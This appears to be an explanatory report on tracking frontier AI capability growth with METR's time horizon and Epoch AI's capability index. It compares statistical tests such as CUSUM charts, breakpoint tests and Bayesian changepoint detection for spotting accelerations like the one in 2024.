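The time horizon bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, rather than on AI scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, used 170 tasks from three collections: HCAST, RE-Bench and a new set of short software tasks. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

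METR first pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours count as two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks in the current set and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

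The next step is to fit a curve to the results. In the version that METR (2026) sets out, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Fitting finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. The formula is the same as the ECI formula, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The scale doesn't have to be set separately, because the difficulties are already in human minutes.

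A model with a time horizon of h has a 50% probability of completing a task of length t when t equals h. At other lengths, its odds of success are (h ÷ t) to the power β. For example, if h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model's odds are 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, an 80% probability, and 1 to 4 on a 16-hour task, a 20% probability.

A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every 4-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with an estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come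 from people with little prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or freelancer, who would take longer than someone already familiar with the project.

### How fast time horizons double

The original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure with 228 tasks. The doubling time depends on both the set of tasks and the starting year:

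| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the earliest models for version 1.1, so the figure in the top right uses the old estimates for those models. Doubling every 196 days means growing about 3.6-fold a year, every 131 days about 7-fold, and every 89 days about 17-fold. The 131-day figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days.

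The new tasks made the trend since 2023 steeper because they lowered estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. That increase alone would make GPT-5 look more than three months further ahead on the old trend, which doubled every 165 days. METR considers the new set an improvement but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

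A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a human needs. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But frontier models crossed most of this range between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes), so some of the rapid growth in that period may come from how the scale measures progress rather than from improvement in the models.

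### How far the measure reaches

METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail, which is why Claude Opus 4.6's interval is wide. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR says none is longer than 30 hours.

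In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The same day, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 16 hours to 55 takes almost eight months. Even for other models, METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, equivalent to more than four months of growth each way. METR attributes most of this uncertainty to which tasks are in the set. Its choice of statistical model also matters, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

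In November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

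Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive. A scale with longer tasks will therefore probably rely more on estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

### How closely the two measures agree

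Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's original horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, and the conversion was:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The combined score predicts time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's original estimates of about 5 minutes and 2.3 hours. It predicted horizons better than most individual benchmarks. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured time horizon.

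The two growth rates also match. Under this conversion, growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, a doubling time of about 4 months (Ho and colleagues round it to 5 in their main text). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its rule of thumb was that 5 points correspond to one doubling, so 15 points a year also means a doubling every 4 months. METR's own figure for models since 2023 is 131 days, or 4.3 months. Some agreement is expected, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's data.

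An R² of 0.85 also means that the two measures can differ for a particular model. If the horizons in the comparison were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between GPT-4's and GPT-5's, a horizon predicted from the capability score would usually be within a factor of two of METR's estimate. Horizons double in about four months, so a model could be on trend in one measure and four months ahead in the other without any real contradiction.

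METR's measure and Ho and colleagues' measure depend on similar skills, so agreement between them is only weak confirmation of a jump. METR's standard tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks are probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. Most answers in both are easy to check automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on problems like these. If a developer found a way to improve models only on checkable problems, both measures would probably rise.

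### What one number hides

The ECI is based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue but adopted for simplicity. The assumption has some support as an approximation, because Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, close to the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so high correlations are to be expected even if the underlying skills are quite separate.

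The exceptions follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, an image-based benchmark, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that a second factor, labelled "Claudiness", explained much of the remaining variation. This factor combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

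A specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a breakthrough confined to biology might not move the index. The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks. If Epoch AI split one programming benchmark into two similar halves, programming would count for more, and models good at it would gain points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also objects, by analogy with IQ, that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability.

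High scores have not guaranteed reliable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest ECI scores, but none of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A gap between benchmark scores and real work is a problem for a baseline mainly if it widens, since an alarm depends on changes in growth. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend would suggest. Five months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern holds, a jump in benchmark scores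 may come with a much smaller change in useful work.

### What "normal" refers to

Both baselines describe record-setting models, but neither covers all of them. The original METR data included 17 state-of-the-art models, and version 1.1 has 11. METR cannot test every model, so it warns against treating its chart as a complete record. In May 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 had no published horizon. Gaps like these can make the next measured model look like a bigger step than it was. The ECI covers more models, but only those with enough public scores. Anthropic's AECI uses a different set of benchmarks, so its values should not be plotted on Epoch AI's trend line.

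Normal growth is a fixed number of points a year on the ECI and a fixed multiple a year on the time horizon, and both rates depend on the years included in the fit. On Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. Starting from GPT-5, the doubling time since 2019 predicts a horizon of about 6 hours for February 2026, half the actual figure. The doubling time since 2023 predicts 8 hours, and the one since 2024 predicts 12, which matches the actual figure. A baseline that starts in 2024 already includes the faster growth of that period, so it cannot show that the growth was unusual.

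## Which statistical tests detect a departure, and how soon?

After choosing a baseline, an analyst needs a rule for deciding which departures to flag as anomalous. Most of the usual ones come from factory inspection and economics. A prediction interval shows whether one new model falls outside the expected range, a control chart tracks the residuals from release to release, and a breakpoint test searches a whole series for the date of a change. Bayesian methods update the probability that a change has happened as new data arrive. Setting any of these methods to detect changes sooner also produces more false alarms.

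To compare the tests, suppose that a capability index rises 15 points a year and that developers have released 12 frontier models, one every two months. Each model should score 2.5 points more than the last. The residuals have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, equal to two months of progress. Right after release 12, growth doubles to 30 points a year. Apart from random scatter, releases 13, 14 and 15 will be 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points above the old trend line, or 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations.

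### A prediction interval for one release

For a quantity with no trend, NIST's *Prediction Limits*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula that for a single new observation becomes:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of past observations, and t is a multiplier that depends on the sample size. For a 95% interval, t is close to 2 in a large sample and higher in a small one. Under the square root, the 1 represents the scatter of the new observation and the 1/n represents uncertainty about the mean. A trend line needs a third term, because an error in the slope matters more the further the forecast is from the middle of the data:

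forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

If the releases are numbered 1 to 12, their mean is 6.5 and the sum of squares in the last term is 143, so for release 13 that term is (13 − 6.5)² ÷ 143 = 0.295. With a t of 2.23, the interval is 2.23 × 2.5 × √(1 + 0.083 + 0.295) ≈ 6.5 points either way, or about 5 months of progress. An analyst who treated the line as exactly known would get only 4.9 points. For a model released a year after release 12, the interval grows to 7.9 points either way.

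A prediction interval works best for detecting a single model far from the trend. If release 13 scored 10 points above the line, or 8 months ahead of trend, the analyst would know at once that it was unusual. The interval is less useful for modest changes. If growth doubled, releases 13 and 14 would probably fall inside their intervals, and release 15, at 7.5 points above the line, would fall just outside an interval of 7.0.

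Repeated use also increases false alarms. An ordinary model has a 2.5% chance of landing above its interval, so six releases a year carry roughly a 14% chance of at least one false upward alarm.

### Control charts for lasting shifts

Factories use control charts to detect when a machine goes out of adjustment. The oldest kind, the Shewhart chart, plots each measurement against fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the centre. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* puts the chance of an ordinary point falling outside these limits at 0.27%, if measurements follow a bell curve. NIST calls such a cut-off arbitrary because the right one depends on how much risk of a needless investigation managers will accept.

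On a chart of the example's residuals, the limits are 7.5 points above and below zero. Values inside the limits can still form a suspicious pattern. NIST describes a series in which the first 25 of 30 values are above the centre line and the last 5 are below it. A Shewhart chart that uses only the outer limits would miss this pattern because it judges each value separately.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. The upward version is:

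Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here zₜ is the latest residual in standard deviations, k is an allowance and h is the alarm limit. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls k the reference value and h the decision interval. A release adds to the sum only if its residual exceeds k, which filters out most ordinary scatter. The sum never drops below zero, so a run of weak models does not delay a later alarm. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift the analyst wants to detect, so the common default of 0.5 is tuned to a lasting shift of one standard deviation.

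With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, the sums after growth doubles are:

| Release | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 3 | 4.5 |

Without scatter, the alarm would come at the third release after the change, six months after release 12. With scatter, it can come earlier or later. The chance of an alarm is about two in three by the third release and about 98% by the fourth.

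CUSUM is most useful for detecting small, lasting jumps in level. SAS's *XCHART Statement* describes it as more efficient than a Shewhart chart for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* lists the average number of observations before an alarm for a two-sided CUSUM with this allowance and limit. The Shewhart figures below are calculated from the normal distribution.

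| Lasting jump in level | Months ahead of trend | Shewhart: average releases to alarm | CUSUM: average releases to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 370 | 168 |
| 1.25 points | 1 | 155 | 27 |
| 2.5 points | 2 | 44 | 8.4 |
| 5 points | 4 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 7.5 points | 6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 points | 8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

A Shewhart chart would take more than seven years on average to catch a jump worth two months of progress, while a CUSUM chart would take about 17 months. The CUSUM chart gives more false alarms, but still only one every 168 releases, or one every 28 years. The Shewhart chart is faster for the largest jumps. A single outlier 10 points above the trend line raises the CUSUM to 3.5, which is below the limit, and the sum falls again if later models are back on trend. An analyst can run both charts to catch both small jumps and large single outliers.

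An analyst who already suspects a change, perhaps after a developer announces a new training method, can start the sum at 2 instead of zero. In Knoth's figures, this cuts the average delay in detecting a jump of one standard deviation from 8.4 observations to 5.3, but it also shortens the average gap between false alarms from 168 observations to 149.

CUSUM has little advantage over the Shewhart chart when growth doubles. Both take about 3.3 releases on average to detect the change, because the residuals grow so quickly. Smaller speed-ups take much longer to detect. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* gives average delays for a stricter limit of 5.62, which makes false alarms much rarer. The delay is 3.8 observations if growth doubles, 5.5 if it rises by half, and 14.7 (about two and a half years in the example) if it rises by a tenth.

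### Tests for a breakpoint

Control charts watch for a change as new data arrive, while a breakpoint test looks back over a whole series to estimate whether its trend changed. The simplest version, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires the analyst to name a date in advance. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after that date, and measures how much the second approach improves the fit:

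F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) ÷ k] ÷ [RSS₂ ÷ (n − 2k)]

RSS₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and RSS₂ is the sum around the two separate lines. k is the number of values that may change at the break, which is 2 for a line (its level and its slope). A large F means the two lines fit much better than chance alone would explain. In the manual for the statistics program Stata, the same test is a single regression with extra terms that apply only from the break date. One term changes the level and another the slope, so the analyst can also test for each change separately.

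A standard test for a break at a known date is valid only if the date was chosen without looking at the data. An analyst who sees a jump on a chart and then tests for a break at that point has already searched for the most favourable date. Donald Andrews's sup-F test accounts for this search by calculating the statistic for every date in the middle of the series and comparing the highest value with a stricter threshold.

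*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives thresholds for k times F, where k is the number of values free to change. With two such values and a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 5.97 for a single date fixed in advance and 11.72 for a search over the middle 70% of the series. A date that just reaches 11.72 would have a p-value of about 0.3% if it had been fixed in advance. Applying the 5.97 threshold to a search would produce false positives well over 10% of the time, because even a 10% rate requires a threshold of 10.00.

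In the example, with the scatter treated as known, doubled growth produces a statistic of 6.4 at the third release after the change. This is enough for a Chow test to detect the change if the analyst had a reason to expect a break right after release 12. Without such a reason, the threshold is higher. The statistic falls just short of it at the fourth release, at 11.3, and passes it at the fifth, at 17.3, so not knowing the date adds four months to the delay.

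Segmented regression also estimates where the trend bends, and analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide whether the bend is worth including:

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + p × ln n

The first term of the BIC falls as the fit improves, and the second adds a penalty for each of the p fitted values. The analyst picks the model with the lowest BIC. Two separate lines and a break date require three more values than one line. With 15 releases, the extra penalty is 3 × ln 15 = 8.1, on roughly the same scale as Andrews's threshold of 11.72. In short series, choosing by BIC therefore finds breaks that are not significant in a sup-F test at the 5% level.

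Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended breakpoint tests to several breaks. Their method finds the set of dates that minimises the total squared error, then tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. It suits long economic series better than a dozen AI models, because fitting three separate lines and two break dates requires estimating eight values, and 12 observations leave little data to test them.

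Breakpoint tests also help distinguish a level jump from a slope change. After four releases with residuals of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best-fitting level jump is 2.5. The squared differences from 2.5 sum to 5, above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84 for one additional fitted value. If the old baseline is exactly right, the four releases therefore favour a slope change over a level jump. After only three releases, the sum is 2, which is below the threshold.

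### A running probability of change

An analyst can calculate the probability that the old trend has ended, instead of relying on a yes-or-no alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does this by tracking the run length, the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run either grows by one or goes back to zero. The analyst has to specify H, the chance of a change at any step. If changes come every 50 releases on average, H is 1/50.

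Several run lengths are possible at any time, each with its own probability. When a new score arrives, the method calculates π, the probability of that score given the data in each possible run, and updates:

weight that the run continues = previous weight × π × (1 − H)

weight that the run resets = sum over all runs of (previous weight × π × H)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probability of each run length. Run lengths that predicted the new score well become more probable. After a real change, short runs gradually become more probable than the old, long one.

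Suppose also that changes in the example come every 12 releases on average, or every two years, and that each change moves scores to a new level, typically about 7.5 points from the old line. If at most one change is allowed, the probability that it has occurred is about 4% after release 13, 26% after release 14 and 94% after release 15. If changes come only every 50 releases, the probability is 77% after release 15 and above 99% after release 16. The choice of H, which sets how often changes are expected, matters most in the first few months, when people most want an answer and there is little data for choosing it.

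Adams and MacKay assume that the data within each run are independent draws from one distribution. Raw scores on a rising trend violate this assumption, so the example uses residuals from the baseline. Treating the new run as a constant level is also wrong after a slope change, but it still gives a high probability of a change because any new level fits better than the old line. An analyst could instead fit a line within each run, but this would require more data.

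The paper's examples had plenty of data: 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, three years of daily stock returns, and more than a century of weekly data on coal mine explosions. Adams and MacKay set the average gap between changes to 250 observations for the first two and 1,000 for the third. At six frontier releases a year, 250 observations would take more than 40 years.

The table compares how soon each method would detect the same doubling of growth, scatter aside:

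| Method | Release after the change | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 95% prediction interval | third | 6 |
| Shewhart chart, 3 standard deviations | fourth | 8 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5 and limit 4 | third | 6 |
| Chow test, date known in advance | third | 6 |
| Sup-F test, date unknown | fifth | 10 |
| Bayesian, change every 12 releases, alarm at 90% | third | 6 |

The methods agree fairly closely because they all use the same few observations, and no choice of test can make up for releases that have not happened yet. At the third release, the new scores differ from the line by only 7.5 points, or three times the ordinary scatter.

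### Where the textbook assumptions fail

These calculations mostly assume independent residuals that follow a bell curve, and the control charts also assume that the analyst knows the true baseline. AI data don't fully meet any of these conditions.

An estimate of the scatter from only 12 releases is imprecise. If the estimate is 2.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 1.7 to 4.4 points. If the true value is 4.4, the CUSUM limit of 10 points is only 2.3 standard deviations, and an upward false alarm would occur about every 26 releases instead of every 336.

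The slope is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.25 points a year. If the true rate is 16.25 points and the analyst estimates 15, ordinary models will drift away from the baseline by 0.08 standard deviations per release. Knoth's figures for drifts of 0.05 and 0.1 imply that even the CUSUM with the stricter limit would then alarm after 15 to 22 releases on average, compared with 1,730 if the baseline were correct. Most such alarms would come from the error in the estimated slope, even though AI progress had not changed.

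Updating the baseline after every release makes a departure harder to detect, because the fitted line shifts towards the new data. Refitting it to all 15 releases after growth has doubled cuts the last residual from 7.5 points to about 4.1. An analyst should therefore freeze the baseline before testing new models and refit it only at planned intervals.

Neighbouring residuals are probably correlated as well. Developers copy each other's methods, several models in a row may come from the same company, and an inaccurate benchmark can affect them all. If the correlation between consecutive residuals is 0.5 and halves with each further release, the average of 12 residuals is only about as precise as the average of four or five independent ones. A CUSUM is especially prone to false alarms in this case because a run of similar small errors looks like a lasting shift.

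*Testing Parameter Stability* finds that Andrews's thresholds for breakpoint tests perform poorly when explanatory variables change slowly over time or when the scatter is uneven. Strictly, the thresholds also do not apply to a variable with a trend, such as the release date. The paper recommends the wild bootstrap. In a common version, the analyst fits a model with no break, randomly flips the signs of its residuals, adds them back to the fitted values and repeats the search for a break. Doing this thousands of times gives a threshold suited to the data, though it cannot make up for having very few observations.

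Using only record scores introduces another bias. A record is the highest of many noisy results, so having more models tends to produce a higher record even if none of them is better. If the scores of equally able models have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of 5 will on average score 2.9 points above the group's mean, and the best of 20 will score 4.7 points above it. Going from 5 to 20 competitive models can therefore raise the record by about 1.8 points without any improvement in ability.

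Record scores are also unlikely to scatter evenly around a line. NIST notes that when a distribution has a long upper tail, three-standard-deviation limits produce more false alarms above the upper limit. In its example of counting rare events, the chance of a false upward alarm rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. When Ho and colleagues tested whether their residuals were normally distributed, one standard test found no significant difference from a normal distribution, but three others did.

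Finally, testing many series raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many dates does. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test would need a rate of about 0.25%, which widens the example's prediction interval from 6.5 points to nearly 12, or more than nine months of progress. This correction is somewhat too strict because capability measures overlap. But if an analyst checks coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and several company-specific trends, then reports only the most striking break, the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

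### An experiment with simulated AI progress

Ho and colleagues tested a detector on artificial data in which they knew whether progress had accelerated. In the simulation, models' true capability rose linearly until a chosen date and then rose faster, while benchmark difficulty kept increasing at the original rate. One example in the paper has 600 models spread over ten years, 30 benchmarks, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units.

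Each model attempted a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers kept only scores away from the floor and ceiling, for example between 5% and 95%. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, as they do with real models. The detector fitted two line segments to the frontier models' estimated capabilities, estimated the breakpoint and compared the slopes on each side. It flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

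The researchers varied the size of the acceleration from twofold to eightfold, the noise from half to four times the normal level, and the share of models that accelerated. With normal noise and every model accelerating, the detector found a doubling of growth within two to three months. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest. When all models accelerated, detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter did.

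The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, perhaps partly because the slope ratio is very unstable just after a possible break. In the worked example, three ordinary releases chosen in advance have about an 8% chance of showing at least double the normal slope. A detector that can choose the breakpoint has many chances to find such a group, so some of the quick detections could have been luck, especially for a true doubling if the detector used the same twofold threshold that the researchers apply to real data.

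False positives were common, averaging 38% in simulations without any acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period, but Ho and colleagues do not break the results down by setting. They call their method "ad hoc" and suggest borrowing from the statistics of time series and sequential testing, the field that includes CUSUM. The probability that a given alarm is right also depends on how often real accelerations happen.

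*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports lower false positive rates. Orban's detector looks for growth whose acceleration is itself increasing. In simulations, it had false positive rates of 5% with low noise and 15% with high noise, and it detected 95% and 85% of true cases, respectively. But Orban did not test it on real AI data, and a change in acceleration is hard to measure in a short series. Calculating that change directly from four consecutive scores multiplies their scatter by about 4.5, so the worked example's scatter of 2.5 points would become 11. Orban smooths the data first, which requires a long record.

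The simulated delay of two to three months is much shorter than the six months in the worked example, mainly because the simulation has more data. It has 600 models over ten years, or five a month, while the example has one every two months. The detector used only the frontier models, but records come more often when there are more models. Public data are sparser than the simulation. Epoch AI's data include about three scored models a month, and the record-setting ones came nearly three months apart.

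The simulation also had less noise, 0.05 units, which is about one month of progress at 0.55 units a year and half the scatter in the example. If the example's releases were that close to the trend, the CUSUM would alarm at the second release, after four months, instead of the third. If five such models also came out every month and the analyst could use all of them, the CUSUM would alarm at the ninth model, in just under two months.

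Tolerating more false alarms can also shorten the delay. Lowering the CUSUM limit from 4 to 1 in the original example would bring the alarm forward to the second release. But ordinary scatter would then set off a false upward alarm about once every 11 releases, which span less than two years.

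## Did the baselines catch the speed-up of 2024?

Frontier models began to improve markedly faster sometime in 2024, so that year is the best available test of a baseline alarm. Analysts can find the change by looking back over the whole series, but an observer at the time would have struggled to detect it. The result would also have depended on seemingly minor choices, such as whether the baseline started in 2021 or 2023.

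### What the full series shows

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to its 17 record-setting ECI scores. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI used the same method on METR's time horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

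The evidence for a speed-up is fairly strong, but its size and date are uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. A fit with two lines had a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line, which Epoch AI translates into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of two lines. These figures also imply a sup-F statistic of about 10, slightly above the roughly 9 needed for significance at the 5% level in a search where only the slope can change.

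Ho and colleagues ran their own detector on the historical data and also found a breakpoint in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 capability units per year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Their alarm level was 2, so the detector did not flag the clearest acceleration on record. With uncertainty as wide as Epoch AI's, it is mostly luck whether the ratio comes out at 1.95 or 2.05. A lower alarm level would have caught this case, but the detector was already prone to false alarms and would have raised more of them.

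Estimates of how much time-horizon growth sped up vary even more. A 40% acceleration would shorten the long-run doubling time from 196 days to 140, but METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which would make growth 2.2 times as fast.

### What an observer could have known at the time

Neither measure existed when the trend changed in 2024. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and Ho and colleagues published the method behind the ECI later that year. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend ironically began when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall.

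*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gave an early published hint of the speed-up. Its abstract states that the time-horizon trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Two recent models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the long-run trend line. The gap remained when METR scored the tasks differently, but METR found it hard to distinguish from noise. In an earlier exploratory analysis, horizons had doubled about every three months among 2024 models alone. METR considered that figure too fragile to extrapolate and collected data on older models instead. This was sensible with so few models, but it also made the recent change less prominent.

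A forecaster watching for errors would not have seen a strong signal either. Ho and colleagues' straight-line forecast from September 2024 was only slightly too low over the next year, even though they deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, just before the first reasoning models.

Repeating Epoch AI's breakpoint search on its published scores, adding one record at a time, shows how slowly the evidence built up. In this table, a positive BIC margin favours a break over a single line:

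| Latest record in the data | Best-fitting break | BIC margin |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Slowdown in March 2022 | +3.7 |
| o1, December 2024 | Slowdown in March 2022 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | Speed-up in April 2024 | −1.5 |
| o3, April 2025 | Speed-up in April 2024 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Speed-up in April 2024 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Speed-up in April 2024 | +3.4 |

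In September 2024, the method would have shown a slowdown, by a slightly wider margin than it later showed the speed-up. The four earliest records fell within about three months and rose by almost 15 points, so later growth looked slow by comparison. A trend with a speed-up first fit the data better than a single line in April 2025, a year after the speed-up supposedly began. The sup-F statistic did not pass 9 until Gemini 3 Pro came out, 19 months after the break. This reconstruction is generous because it uses final scores, which draw on benchmarks that were not available in 2024.

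A baseline frozen in April 2024 and fitted to the seven records since December 2021 would not have flagged Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model was 11.5 points above the trend line, or 17 months ahead of trend, but the seven records scatter so widely that the 95% prediction interval for that month extends about 20 points either side of the line.

Leaving out a few old models makes the alarm sound immediately instead of never, but it also exaggerates the jump. If the baseline starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and uses the scores in the ECI's September 2026 version, the five records up to June 2024 give a slope of only 2.3 points a year, with little scatter. In September 2024, o1-mini was 7.4 points above that line, well outside an interval of 4.9 points, so the alarm would have sounded on the day of its release. But the same baseline would have put o1-mini more than three years ahead of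 trend, which is not credible.

Epoch AI has since published a 90% prediction interval for ordinary (non-reasoning) models, which is a reasonable compromise, although it uses some data from after the event. When o1-mini came out, it scored 136.6, just under the interval's upper limit of 137.7. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 against an upper limit of 139.2, so an observer with good data could have had solid grounds for suspicion that month. The observer could not have been confident that the growth rate itself had changed until the middle of 2025, after o3 and several other strong releases.

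### A contest between eight curves

A break found in hindsight may be no use for prediction. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore fitted each candidate curve to early data and tested it on later data. The study covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. There were eight curves, where t is time in years:

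| Curve | Formula or rule | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for ordinary models, another for reasoning models | A possible jump and a new rate |
| Line with a possible bend | One or two segments, chosen by BIC | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly accelerating |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily accelerating |
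| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Accelerating |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Accelerating by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to at least the first four or five data points, used it to predict the later ones, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months, a measure it had chosen in advance. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between records by interpolation so that a burst of releases would not be mistaken for faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

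The reasoning split, which has a jump and a second line two to three times steeper than the first, performed best overall on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Epoch AI tested this ranking by dropping observations and checking whether another curve then performed best. Several accelerating curves also did well on any single measure, so the study is stronger evidence for an acceleration than for a particular growth rate.

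This contest is closer to real forecasting than a breakpoint search is, but it still uses some hindsight. Epoch AI estimated the slopes without looking ahead, but it already knew which two groups to put the models in. The first ECI forecasts used data only up to June 2024, when no reasoning models were public, so a forecaster at the time could not have fitted a second line to them.

A single line did best only on WeirdML V2, which limits models to five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, so the new training methods may have helped less there.

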